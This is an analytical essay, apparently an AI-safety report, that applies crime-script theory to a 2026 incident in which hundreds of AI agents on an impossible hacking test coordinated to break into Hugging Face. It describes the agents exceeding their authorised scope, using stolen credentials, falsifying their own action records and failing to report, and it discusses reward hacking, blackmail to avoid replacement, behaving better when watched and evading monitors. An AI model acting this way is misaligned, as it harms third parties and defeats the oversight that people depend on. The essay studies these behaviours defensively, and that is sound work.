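The reward did matter, though. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents had to break into, and it seems to have lost interest once the agents it sent to look found no connection. OpenAI might have removed the main reason for the attack by telling the agents exactly how it would score them. The agents would then have handed in flags they had calculated and spoiled the test results, which is a much smaller problem.

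An agent's motives are in one respect easier to anticipate than a burglar's, because someone has written down the agent's task. An analyst can ask what resources would help the agent complete that task, honestly or dishonestly, and who holds those resources. Asking this would also have helped an analyst identify the nearly worthless test tokens in the stranger's wallet. It is less useful for an agent like ROME, whose cryptocurrency mining did nothing for its assigned work.

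### Impossible tasks as precipitators

All four of Wortley's kinds of precipitator were present in July. Exposed credentials and a busy message board were prompts. Requests and assignments from other agents were pressures. Seeing hundreds of others already taking part made the attack seem permissible. The provocation was a task that no agent could complete as instructed.

The evidence for the provocation is strong. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that between 30 and 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 93 percent of those discussed on the message board, so relative to their numbers they were

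(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as the other 700. Part of the difference may be a matter of time, because an agent that can't finish goes on working and has longer to stumble on the board. Either way, the task was a feature of the setting that OpenAI could have changed.

In a similar case, AISI accidentally misconfigured a cybersecurity test so that nobody could solve it. The model taking the test wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

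OpenAI's review of its training supports Cornish and Clarke's view that provocations mostly affect offenders who are already primed to react. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded for a perfect answer. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

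This sort of probing became more common during at least one of the training runs that produced the research model behind most of the attack. Training had therefore taught the model that a task that seems impossible may have a solution outside the permitted limits. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym then gave it hundreds of opportunities to look for such solutions. Fixing those tasks would have removed the opportunities, but the model would still have tended to look outside the limits when a task seemed impossible.

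### Which type of offender

The antisocial predator fits the start of the July attack least well of Cornish and Clarke's three offender types. A predator arrives intending to offend, but these agents started with an assigned task and usually turned to cheating when they couldn't do it.

The mundane offender, who needs an excuse, fits these agents better. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but noted "task impossible, peers doing it", and continued. An employee who pads an expense claim might reason similarly.

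A few agents had scruples that changed what they did. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but went on using stolen credentials. A third found it could send email from a system the agents had taken over. It thought of politely asking a researcher for access to a private dataset, and asked for permission on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (deceiving or manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent obeyed.

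The agent that vetoed the email has the same name as the one that found the Hugging Face credentials and built the first malicious dataset. If they were the same agent, it objected to an unwanted email but not to a break-in. People are inconsistent too, but most of us have some idea what other people will refuse to do. We have much less experience with agents, and a planner who relied on their scruples would have had trouble guessing that the email would be the step that drew an objection.

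When the attack began, the agents best matched the provoked offender, with the impossible task as the provocation. A person who throws a punch in a crowded bar usually calms down, but the agents became more organised over several days and broke through defences that would have stopped most people, which made them more like predators. Measures against provocation could therefore have reduced the number of agents that looked for a way to cheat, but only barriers were likely to stop those that had found one.

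None of the agents warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they saw no way to do it, though they didn't look for one. A channel for reporting problems from inside a sandbox would make compliance easier, as litter bins do, and would take little work to provide. The agents might not have used it much in July, but one early report could have been enough in an attack that lasted days.

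### Rules and excuses

The ExploitGym agents had already been told to use only the specified weakness. They treated this rule mainly as a fact about scoring and put their effort into appearing to have followed it. If an offender sees a rule as a condition for reward, the rule may only change how the offender cheats.

Experiments suggest that rules have some effect. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, an agent that managed a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models tried to blackmail him. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or use personal information as leverage made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the scenario left the agent few other ways to avoid replacement,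 so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use today.

OpenAI measured a much larger effect after the July attack. Break-ins fell, possibly by more than a hundredfold, when its models ran with customers' safeguards. Those safeguards combine instructions to stay within bounds with extra software, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the instructions. The result is preliminary, but it is the best sign so far that many of the agents were closer to mundane offenders than their behaviour in July suggested.

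Removing excuses may be less effective if the agent can invent new ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July test in a simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

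A human offender who tells himself that the insurance will pay is using the same kind of excuse. The usual remedy is to remove the excuse, here by telling the model clearly that the people are real. The second finding suggests that this will sometimes fail, because the model attacked even though it could already give the right answer. A model can judge an act one way when asked about it and behave differently during a task.

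### When the agent suspects a test

In its 2025 study, Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. The model used blackmail in about 55 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was being tested. Its statements may not reflect what caused its choices, but the gap is what we would expect if the model behaved better when it thought it was being watched.

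Models have since come to recognize tests routinely, which is called evaluation awareness. In AISI's pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon even wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and a belief need not change its behaviour. Anthropic has tried to measure the influence more directly, using tools that read a model's internal activity. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2, these readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36 percent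 for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic says very little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model believes it is in a test in a share s of runs. It misbehaves at rate a when it believes this and at rate b when it doesn't. The overall rate is

s × a + (1 − s) × b

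If a model suspected a test in 96 percent of test runs, and misbehaved at Claude Opus 4's rates of 6.5 percent when it suspected a test and 55 percent when it didn't, testing would find misbehaviour in about 8 percent of runs. If the same model suspected a test in only a tenth of similar situations in its ordinary work, it would misbehave in about 50 percent of them. These numbers come from different models and tests and don't describe any real system, but they show that a model can misbehave rarely under observation and often elsewhere.

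A model's belief that it is being tested can also make it more likely to misbehave. Every agent that attacked Hugging Face knew it was taking a test, and this didn't restrain it. Claude attacked real companies in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests partly because it had been told that everything was simulated. The belief that someone is watching may act as a guardian in a test of honesty or obedience, but it can serve as an excuse in a hacking exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model wrote that the situation wasn't real.

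Good behaviour is harder to interpret. AISI found that two earlier Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that they had behaved well because they recognised the test. Announcing a guardian can also reduce the evidence. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a program was monitoring them, so finding fewer suspicious thoughts in that reasoning doesn't show that the agents had fewer.

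### The case for deterrence

Deterrence could plausibly work better on advanced agents than on people. Human offenders are often drunk, angry or in a hurry. A capable agent with goals that extend beyond its current task would have much to lose and might weigh the risk more carefully.

Suppose success is worth B to the agent, detection would cost it L, and it puts the probability of detection at p. Going ahead is worthwhile if

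(1 − p) × B > p × L, or equivalently p < B / (B + L)

An agent whose run is about to end anyway may have little to lose from being caught. If that loss is a tenth of what it would gain by succeeding undetected, only a probability of detection above 91 percent will deter it. An agent that expects to be deleted if caught, and so to lose everything it could otherwise achieve, has much more to lose. If its loss would be 99 times its gain, a 1 percent chance of detection is enough. Monitoring that catches 2 percent of attempts would therefore deter the second agent but not the first.

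The argument is sound but incomplete. The July agents lend it some support, because they did weigh the risks that mattered to them. But an agent that calculates this well would respond just as carefully to a drop in p. It would behave well while the monitoring was good, wait for a gap, and have good reason to look for one. A dummy camera may deter burglars for years, but it is unlikely to deter an agent that can inspect the software behind it.

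Deterring an agent through visible monitoring also makes tests less informative. The better the agent is at weighing the risk of getting caught, the less its behaviour under observation reveals about its behaviour elsewhere. A developer could still reasonably use visible monitoring to control such an agent day to day, provided the monitoring is real and nobody takes good behaviour as proof that it is no longer needed.

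### Retraining the offender

An AI developer can alter the offender directly and apply the change to every copy it runs, an option criminologists never had.

OpenAI is adding material about unauthorised access and harm to third parties to the early stages of model training. In later stages, it will reduce the rewards for exploiting flaws in the scoring, train models to resist requests that reach them through unverified channels, and use automated judges to discourage unsafe behaviour while models learn to do tasks. It will also step in when misbehaviour during training reaches set thresholds. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it, which is a more complete response than any court could impose on a human offender.

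If retraining works, fewer agents will ever look for an opening, including openings no analyst has thought of, which is an advantage over measures tied to particular scenes. However, training rewarded the probing in the first place. OpenAI had patched most of the forms of cheating it knew about, but others got through, and it says training on this scale makes it difficult to ensure that every task has a legitimate solution. Training that penalises the misbehaviour a judge detects can also reward a model for misbehaving in ways the judge misses.

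Evaluation awareness also makes it hard for developers to test whether retraining has worked. AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested in recreations of the July incident, and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models had improved through training or had just recognised the test. Records of ordinary use could help settle the question, since models have less reason to suspect a test there, but only if someone monitors that use closely enough to notice when a model oversteps.

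## Where the assumption of a single, bounded offender breaks down

Cornish's car thief has one body, so he can break into only one car at a time, and he needs sleep. To get help, he must find someone he trusts and share the proceeds. He also has habits, which make his methods worth recording. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 differed from him in all these ways, though in some by less than one might expect.

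### Who counts as the offender

Hugging Face's investigators worked from their own records and from logs recovered from the outside machine that the attack came through. In their timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, they write about "the agent" and what it inferred, as if there were one attacker. OpenAI's transcripts show that about 700 agents took part. An analyst with only the logs could easily have written a crime script that attributed all the activity to one offender.

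Even with the transcripts, it is hard to say what the offender was. It could be a single run, meaning one agent working on one task until its reasoning budget runs out. It could also be the model that nearly all the agents ran on, or the whole group of agents. The choice matters because a script follows an offender from scene to scene, and in July the runs changed while the sequence continued. About ten hours after one agent set up the main message board, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself. The first agent sent it a file of notes on the work so far, and the new agent became the board's chief organiser.

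Wijk and colleagues estimate that the organiser sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20 percent on 9 July and about 5 percent by 11 July. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it, sometimes through intermediaries. The organiser had considerable influence but did not command the group. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, and after they stopped, a different one helped coordinate the remaining work on 13 July.

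A script for such a group should therefore list its cast by role rather than by individual, with roles such as organiser, recruiter and tester. Stopping the run that holds a role doesn't eliminate the role, because another run can read the notes and take over.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

The agents badly wanted to know how the scorer worked, but they expected it to run only after an agent had submitted its answer, and submitting ended the agent's run. To get around this, an agent could leave behind a "trip-wire", a small program that would report to the message board when scoring began. The agent gained nothing from the report, and a faulty trip-wire could make the agent fail. In other experiments, agents tried to disable the program they had to break into, hoping that an easier version would replace it. If no replacement came, they had almost no chance of completing their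 task.

The organiser often assigned a long-running agent as a recruiter to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. Some recruits were reluctant. One promised to disable its target, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told the recruit that it had nothing to lose, because it had already seen the flag by improper means, and that the result could save hundreds. The recruit wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget, but decided to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

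A different agent volunteered to try something that might crash its own environment and promised to report the result, but it never did. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

These sacrifices look like devotion, but they may have required very little of it. Suppose an agent still has a chance c of passing its own task and would lose that chance by running an experiment. The result would raise the chances of n other agents by d each, and the agent gives another agent's success a weight w compared with its own. The experiment is worthwhile to the agent if

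w × n × d > c

Biologists use a similar inequality, Hamilton's rule, to explain why worker bees die for their hive. If the result would raise the chances of 300 agents (n) by one percentage point each (d), n × d is 3. An agent with a 1 percent chance of success left would then volunteer if it valued another agent's success at more than 1/300 of its own. An agent with a 90 percent chance would volunteer only if it valued another agent's success at more than 30 percent of its own.

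The transcripts fit this fairly well. Several volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway because they had seen the flag. One that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By contrast, the trip-wire's inventor removed its own trip-wire before submitting because it was over 90 percent sure it already had the right flag.

The agents still needed some regard for one another, but it need not have come from a sense of being the same individual. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also joined in, and one of them reproduced an attack that the research model's agents had developed. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, which may explain the cooperation better than shared weights do. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding among the agents and found only a few explicit exchanges of favours.

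### Trust among thieves and among copies

Human offenders find it difficult and risky to rely on others for help. In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), the economist Peter Reuter argued that illegal businesses tend to stay small, partly because they cannot enforce agreements in court and every employee is a possible informer. The sociologist Diego Gambetta described in *Codes of the Underworld* (2009) how criminals try to prove they are trustworthy, for example by giving a partner compromising information about themselves.

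The danger from informers grows quickly with the size of the group. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance of informing, the chance that nobody in a group of n informs is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90 percent for a group of ten but less than 0.1 percent for a group of 700. Yet none of the July agents alerted a human. Either each agent's chance of doing so was far below 1 percent, or their decisions were not independent, which is plausible given that nearly all of them ran on one model and had similar instructions.

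That dependence could also help a developer. If training makes one copy willing to report an attack, it will probably make the others willing too, so any copy in a group of 700 might report it.

Cooperation also required little sacrifice from the agents in July because they were after information, which one agent can have without leaving less for the rest. Copies of a model that stole computing time would have to divide it, as thieves divide stolen money. Campedelli lists competition for data and processing power among the ways groups of agents may break down. The July attack is therefore weak evidence of how copies would treat one another while acquiring something scarce.

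The agents did have trouble with trust, but mostly because they could not be sure who had written a message. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys so others could check who sent them. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

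The agents also interfered with one another. One told the others to leave some shared work alone, then found that somebody had overwritten it. Another allowed about 40 seconds for objections from the board before going ahead with a risky plan. A third considered keeping a method to itself, because a "swarm" of agents using it might lead someone to fix the flaw it exploited. A large group of copies may have little to fear from betrayal, but its activity attracts attention. Heavy use of the package service had already caused the outage of 4 July and brought in OpenAI's security staff.

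### Time and place without a body

The criminologist Majid Yar argued in 2005 that routine activity theory, which requires offender and target to meet, fits the internet poorly, because distance means little there and people's activity follows no stable daily pattern. The theory fits the July agents even less well, because their programs stayed in OpenAI's sandboxes while they acted on Hugging Face's servers through someone else's machine. They did not need a direct connection to the servers they had captured, because they left instructions in a public dataset and a program on the servers collected them every five seconds.

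In this case, the agents "met" the target for as long as they had a working path to it and a credential it accepted. An analyst can record those conditions for each scene instead of a location. A guardian then only needs to be somewhere along the path, which could be at OpenAI, Hugging Face or the company whose machine the agents were using.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. This averages one action every 22 seconds for four and a half days, a pace no individual burglar could keep up. Spread over 700 agents, it is only about 25 actions each. The true figures are higher because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered, but the group still did not depend on any one agent being fast. According to Fortune (2026), most of the actions failed, and the few that worked were enough, whereas a single burglar would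 not have time for thousands of failed attempts.

The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours. Skilled human intruders can be that fast too, so speed alone does not distinguish software from people. But it leaves defenders very little time, since companies typically take days to detect an intruder.

The agents' first command ran on a Saturday afternoon, UTC. None of the published accounts discusses whether weekend staffing made a difference, but the example suggests that the half of routine activity theory concerning guardians still applies, since many of them have daily routines and software does not. Guardians can also hand some of their work to software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted system first detected the attack and that AI agents analysed the attackers' log.

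An AI offender is also limited by its computing budget. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan expects that what a state or group can do in a network will soon depend on its token throughput, the amount of text its models can process over time, rather than the number of hackers it employs. In the July attack, token budgets already determined which agents could take on long projects and which ones the recruiters approached. A developer sets the budget for an agent that runs on its machines, while an agent that pays for its own computing power is limited by its money, much as a human gang is.

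### Routine and improvisation

The experienced offenders Cornish describes stick to a few methods that work, but a capable agent can keep inventing new ones. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents left one another messages in files, in folder names, in labels attached to stored items and in the addresses of web pages that didn't exist. A script written in May that gave the method as "leaves a file" would have been out of date by July. When one agent could not fetch some data directly, it combined several public web tools that weren't designed for that purpose.

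New methods can also spread quickly. On 11 July, one agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose confidential files, and a second agent reproduced the method and posted it on the board. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent, although some may have joined only briefly. By comparison, Dutch car thieves took about ten years to find a way round the immobiliser.

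But a discovery does not automatically reach every copy. On 9 July, an agent announced a way to falsify part of the record of its own actions, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had managed something similar. At least three agents seem to have found such methods earlier, but their methods did not spread. One stopped running seconds after it succeeded, and the other two apparently never posted code that was easy to reuse. The order of events is uncertain because Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times. Still, the pattern resembles what happened on the fraud forum that Hutchings and Pastrana studied, where a method spread when someone wrote a usable tutorial.

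The agents also had something like habits. OpenAI's review found that training had occasionally rewarded models for communicating through improvised channels. During one training run, such communication did not become more frequent overall, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents should not have had, increased sharply. Every agent running on the finished model starts with whatever tendencies the model learned this way. An analyst can therefore look for habits by running many copies of the model through the same scene, which is easier than interviewing human offenders. The analyst has to repeat the test when the developer changes the model.

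### Functions instead of methods

If methods change this easily, a script could list the functions an agent has to perform and treat each method as one example of how to perform them. The table does this for four functions from the July attack and the events around it.

| Function | Methods the agents used | What the methods had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Share information | Files, folder names, addresses of invented pages, public datasets | A place where one agent can write and others can read |
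| Reach the internet | Different flaws in the package service in May and July | A service within the agents' reach that has its own internet connection |
| Use someone's account | Credentials exposed in public, credentials read from a server, forged credentials | A system that accepts a credential from whoever presents it |
| Pass on unfinished work | Notes for a successor, reusable code, leftovers that later agents found | Storage that outlasts a run |

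The last column is the main benefit of working this way because it shows conditions that a new method would probably also need. A defender who reads only the middle column will fix one method at a time, as OpenAI did in early July.

Functions seem more stable than methods. Hugging Face's investigators write that, once inside, the attacker followed a "standard escalation shape". It explored the system, installed a tool, set up a way to send the tool commands and moved deeper into the network. Hutchins and colleagues' Kill Chain, which they based on human intruders, has much the same steps. OpenAI likewise concludes that attacks by groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", although it warns that they need not proceed in a straight line. Hundreds of agents can work on different scenes at once, and when one agent completes a scene, all of them can move on to the next.

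Cornish, who preferred specific tracks to general scripts, would reasonably have objected that an engineer can't tell from "reach the internet" which setting to change. The script should therefore keep the methods but list each one under its function, with the date and the model that used it, so that an analyst can replace a method without rewriting the sequence.

### Whether machines will imitate people

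How much an analyst can borrow from human crime depends partly on whether machines will simply imitate people, a question Campedelli raises. If they do, our familiarity with human behaviour will help us anticipate their actions, even if nobody understands how they work inside. There is some reason to expect imitation, because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. Some researchers already use them as stand-ins for people in experiments.

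Campedelli doubts that models will keep behaving like humans. High-quality human text is limited, so developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. He uses a formal model to show that behaviour can drift further from human behaviour with each round of such training unless the data include enough human text. He does not establish how fast this will happen or whether developers will let it. Rewards also shape a model's behaviour, regardless of what it learned from human text. For example, training taught OpenAI's models to probe their surroundings.

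Campedelli also asks whether theories of learned crime can explain what agents do to one another. Edwin Sutherland's differential association theory of 1939 holds that people learn crime from close associates and are more likely to offend when the attitudes around them favour breaking the law. Ronald Akers and colleagues expanded this into social learning theory in 1979, adding rewards and imitation. Campedelli cites a review of many studies, which found strong support for the influence of associates and weaker support for imitation and rewards.

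Peer influence may explain why newcomers to the message board, who found hundreds of agents attacking Hugging Face, soon joined them. But copies of one model with similar impossible tasks might have behaved alike without any influence, just as two of them independently invented personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart. Criminologists have a similar difficulty with delinquent friends, who may have influenced one another or may have become friends because they were already alike. The jump in participation on 11 July is better evidence of influence, since neither the model nor the tasks changed that morning. Even so, the agents may have responded more to a newly available method than to their peers' attitudes, in which case opportunity explains the jump at least as well as learning does.

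Campedelli has his own reservations about applying these theories to machines. A machine learns statistically and, in his view, without consciousness. Because it lacks guilt and empathy, rewards may affect it differently than they affect people. It may also imitate others much faster and on a far larger scale. The goal it is optimising, rather than anyone's persuasion, may incline it towards an offence. He offers these as hypotheses for researchers to test.

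An agent can learn from what it reads during a run without any change to the model's weights, but it loses that learning when the run ends, whereas a person who joins a gang of thieves remembers what they taught him. This difference already matters for a crime script. The July agents depended on the message board to carry lessons from one run to the next, so when OpenAI wiped the board on 6 July, it removed those lessons, which a court could not do with a gang. The wipe did not remove what the model had learned in training.

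### Offenders who were never single

Much of this would be familiar to a criminologist who studies organised crime, because the single offender was always a simplification. Cornish's account of ringing already had five participants, not all of them willing. An employee who defrauds his company doesn't have to travel to his target, because he already sits in front of it. A botnet, a network of infected computers under one person's control, acts from thousands of places at once. Campedelli cites 2015 work by van der Wagen and Pieters that treats botnets as hybrid criminal networks of people and machines.

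Tong (2025), in *The New Actor*, describes AI as a new participant in crime, alongside the perpetrator, the victim and the justice system, but concludes that AI-enabled crime still fits existing criminological frameworks for now. That conclusion rests on literature from 2020 to 2024, and most of the crimes Tong discusses, unlike the July attack, begin with a human who intends to commit them and profits from the result.

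The agents nevertheless organised themselves much as people do. They appointed owners for shared projects, set deadlines, put work on hold and apologised for false alarms. In one case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding. A teammate looked up how long others had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and took over when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. Human software teams behave similarly, and the models were presumably trained on a great deal of writing about them. For now, then, human cases remain a good source of scenes and roles for a script about AI agents.

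Gangs and botnets are a poorer guide to how large a group of AI agents can become and how long it can last. A gang grows slowly because each recruit is a risk, and a botnet has an operator whom the police can arrest. In July, more than a thousand agents found one another within days, and no person was directing them. OpenAI had unknowingly supplied the recruits by launching so many agents with similar problems at once.

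## Choosing which stages to block

A crime script usually has more intervention points than an organisation has the resources to protect. Estimating how likely an AI agent is to get through each scene helps an analyst compare these points. Nobody has reliable estimates yet, so the worked examples use illustrative numbers.

### From one attempt to many

Ozer and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of five stages, and the same works for a script of any length. If p₁ is the chance of getting through the first scene, p₂ the chance of getting through the second after completing the first, and so on, an attempt succeeds with probability

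P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

In an illustrative script with five scenes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, an attempt succeeds once in 100,000 tries. Halving the chance of success at any one scene halves the chance that the whole attempt succeeds, so the developer can choose the scene that is easiest to protect.

If an agent can try several tracks, it fails only if every track fails. With K independent tracks, the probability that at least one succeeds is

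1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − P_K)

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use both formulas in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They intend their method for loss of control as well as misuse, but have mainly tested it on cyber attacks.

The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts. The probability that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 1 percent over 1,200 attempts and 63 percent over 100,000. The first success takes 1/P attempts on average, where P is the chance of success per attempt, so here it takes 100,000.

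A low risk per attempt can therefore be misleading. Ozer and colleagues simulated a 0.3 percent risk under strong controls. If 1,200 agents each made one independent attempt at that risk, the chance of at least one incident would be about 97 percent.

### What sharing changes

These formulas assume that every attempt starts from the beginning. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face passed on what they had learned, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached milestones none of them could have reached alone.

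Suppose that once an agent solves a scene, it stays solved for every agent. The group tries the first scene until someone succeeds, which takes 1/p₁ tries on average, and then moves on to the second. The average total is a sum:

1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₖ

If a script has five scenes and each try at a scene has a 10 percent chance of success, agents that share their progress need an average of 10 tries per scene, or 50 in all. Isolated agents, which start again after each failure, need an average of 100,000 attempts at the script. Halving the chance of success at one scene doubles the isolated agents' average to 200,000 attempts, but raises the sharing agents' average only to 60 tries. Separating agents therefore makes every other barrier more effective, because each barrier then multiplies the number of attempts needed instead of adding to it.

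Sharing also affects which barriers to choose. Suppose a developer can make either two scenes ten times as hard or one scene a hundred times as hard. Isolated agents would need 10 million attempts either way. Agents that share would need 230 attempts against the two weaker barriers and 1,040 against the single stronger one. One very strong barrier is therefore better than two fairly strong ones against a group that shares, provided the group can't go around it.

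An agent working alone can also keep its own progress for as long as it runs. The table gives the chance that at least one of 100 agents completes the illustrative five-scene script if each agent keeps its own progress from one solved scene to the next.

| Tries allowed per agent | Agents kept separate | Agents share solved scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 15% | Almost 100% |
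| 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |

The developer has to both limit each agent to a few tries and stop the agents from sharing what they learn. If they can share, the limit achieves almost nothing. Separating them achieves little without the limit, because each agent could keep trying for long enough to succeed on its own.

The calculation assumes that tries are independent, but agents running on the same model may all fail in the same place. If the 10 percent is the chance that a software flaw exists at all, a thousand tries are no more likely to succeed than one competent try. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gives limits for such cases. If each of N agents has the same chance p of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is between p and N times p, capped at 100 percent.

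A developer can directly undermine the second assumption, that solved scenes stay solved. If a login expires or someone rebuilds a captured machine, the agents have to repeat that scene, and the total rises back towards the much larger figure for isolated agents.

Sharing may also change the probabilities. Agents can pass on mistakes, as they did with the imaginary scorer in July, or combine partial discoveries into something none of them had. Bouke therefore treats it as a hypothesis that sharing works like one larger budget of attempts, and proposes testing this by comparing groups that share with groups that don't, at the same total budget.

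### Scenes that every track must pass

Fault trees are a standard way for engineers to look for unavoidable steps. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that guarantees the outcome, but would not if any one of them were removed. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) applies the idea to computer networks. In its example, compromising both a cloud supplier and a login service would make the whole control system untrustworthy.

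In a fault tree for an AI escape, each minimal cut set corresponds roughly to a track. Every escape must include any scene that appears in all the tracks. If there is no such scene, the analyst looks for the smallest group of scenes that includes at least one from every track.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 10 percent chance of reaching the internet and can then try three ways of gaining a foothold, each with a 20 percent chance. Its overall chance is

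0.1 × (1 − 0.8³) ≈ 4.9 percent

Halving the AI's chance of reaching the internet reduces its overall chance of success to 2.4 percent, while completely blocking one of the three footholds reduces it only to 3.6 percent. Murray and colleagues also calculate shared steps separately, because treating the three tracks as independent would count the internet connection three times and give 5.9 percent.

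In this example, the agent can try all three footholds. Murray and colleagues use another kind of gate when choosing one method rules out the others, perhaps because a second attempt would expose the intruder. The agent's chance is then 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percent. If one foothold is blocked and the agent knows to choose another, its chance stays at 2 percent, which is complete displacement.

No scene in the escape script is common to all three tracks. In the exfiltration and remote-action tracks, the agents need a connection across the boundary, but in the third, a person can carry the weights out on a disk. A developer therefore needs at least two measures, one for the agents' connections and one for people's access to the weights.

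Real cases also suggest blocking the path across the boundary. Bouke examined 22 incidents from 2025 and 2026, and in 19 of them an environment meant to be isolated had an open route to the outside. But incidents often come to light because something got out, so this sample probably exaggerates how often such routes are open.

A scene can also look unavoidable because the analyst has missed a track. Dehghanniri warns that a poor script makes it harder to find cost-effective measures, and here a missed track could lead to a large investment in a barrier that agents can bypass.

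### Detection and response

The more an agent does, the more chances a monitor has to notice it. If a monitor has probability q of noticing any one action, the probability that it notices at least one of m independent actions is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered had an illustrative 0.1 percent chance of triggering an alert, the chance of no alert at all would be 0.999¹⁷⁶⁰⁰, or about 1 in 44 million. The first alert would come after 1,000 actions on average, or about six hours at the attack's average pace.

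The actions were not really independent, because many were steps in the same manoeuvre. The timeline Schneier quotes groups them into about 6,280 clusters. If a monitor had only one chance per cluster, the probability of missing everything would rise to only about 1 in 535.

An alert does not stop an attack unless someone acts on it. If D is the probability of detection and R the probability that someone responds in time, the probability of stopping the attack is

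D × R

When D is almost 1, the result is almost equal to R. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June but staff let the run continue, so a more sensitive monitor would not have helped. The speed of the response also matters, because at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents could take another 900 actions during a response that takes five and a half hours.

The detection figure also doesn't hold if one flaw can disable every monitor. If the agents have, say, a 5 percent chance of finding such a flaw, the chance of missing the attack is at least 5 percent, however many actions they take. That is about two million times the original figure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same point with ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 10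 percent if each fails whenever the others do.

Adding a mediocre monitor that fails for different reasons may therefore be more useful than improving a good one. In the 5 percent example, a second monitor that misses half of all attacks but doesn't share the flaw would cut the risk to about 2.5 percent. After the July attack, OpenAI likewise called for several independent controls for each security objective. Its earlier controls had relied heavily on the shared package service.

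### Giving up before an escape

A monitor that can stop a run competes with the agent to end it. Bouke's model has four ways for a run to end. At each attempt, the agent has probability e of escaping, s of completing its task properly and g of stopping safely, for example by reporting that the task is impossible, while a monitor stops the run with probability d. If these probabilities stay constant and the run has no time limit, the chance that it eventually ends in escape is

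e / (e + s + g + d)

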